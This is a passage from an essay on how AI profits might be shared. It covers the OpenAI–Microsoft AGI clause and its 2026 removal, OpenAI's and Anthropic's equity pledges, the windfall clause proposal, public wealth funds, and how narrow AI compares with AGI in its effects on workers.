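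OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had an incentive to deny it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. They also reduced how much money depended on the panel's decision. According to OpenAI, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI. The deal also ended the ban on Microsoft doing its own AGI research.

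In April 2026 the two companies dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will share revenue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of what its technology can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the reported trigger was a commercial dispute over OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might violate their contract.

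Just over four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Brockman welcomed the AGI era. If the clause had still been in force, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to ask the panel to assess his belief. As it is, Microsoft gains from OpenAI's success whether or not OpenAI has reached AGI, since it owned roughly 27% of the company in October 2025.

### Promises to share the gains

When OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation can also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether this is better for the public than the old cap depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table compares the stake, excluding those extra shares, with a hypothetical cap that lets investors take the first $1 trillion.

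| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth more than the earlier cap on investors' returns if OpenAI is an ordinary success, because the foundation gains from any profit, not only from profit above the cap. But the cap would have given the public far more if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily valuable, which was the outcome OpenAI designed it for. New investors can also dilute the stake.

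Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The co-founders say they will donate 80% of their own equity. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values their pledge at $112 billion, and the fund, staff pledges and company matches at up to $156 billion.

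These are very large sums, but the terms are vague. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company hasn't disclosed the baseline or explained how it will calculate the milestones. Suppose Anthropic became ten times as valuable as the baseline. If each milestone is 50% above the previous one, the company would pass five of them and the fund could hold 15% of the shares. If each milestone adds half of the original baseline, the company would pass 18 and the fund could hold 41%. In both cases the board could decide to add nothing to the fund.

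Anthropic also owns the fund outright. The company says it "might explore" direct payments to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI, but nobody outside Anthropic has an obvious right to demand them.

A windfall clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), would be more binding. Well before it had any AGI profits, a company would sign a contract to give away part of them if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. For example, it might promise 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the company made $2 trillion, it would give away 20% of the $800 billion above that threshold, or $160 billion.

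Companies should find this promise easy to make, because they would owe nothing unless they became richer than any company in history. But it does nothing for people who lose work before then. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both still losing money, would owe nothing today. A company that did become that rich might be powerful enough to ignore the contract or move its profits elsewhere.

Governments could share the gains without relying on companies' promises. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Such a fund could give citizens a claim on AI profits that no company's board could withdraw. But it would work best in the country where the profits arise. A call-centre worker in Manila could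 lose her job to an American company's AI and have no claim on the US fund.

### Which gains would narrow AI also bring?

Narrow AI could provide many of the gains people already enjoy. Claude Code, one of Anthropic's main sources of growth, could have come from a company that only wanted to help programmers. Users of narrow tools also receive consumer surplus. For example, Google DeepMind gives researchers AlphaFold's predictions for free. Chip makers would still have customers but would probably sell fewer chips, because specialised systems such as AlphaFold need far less computing power than the largest general models.

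Investors have more to lose from a switch to narrow AI. Narrow tools might be profitable, but not profitable enough to justify $900 billion of computing commitments. Developers might also find it harder to raise money for research that has no immediate customer. Some of the current gains therefore depend on investors' hopes for something broader, even if AGI never arrives.

For workers, the main difference between narrow AI and AGI is whether they could move to work that AI can't do. An AI system that can only translate could push translators' wages down towards the cost of the compute that replaces them, but a translator could still retrain as a teacher or a nurse. AGI in Restrepo's sense could do those jobs too, so she would still be competing with AI after retraining.
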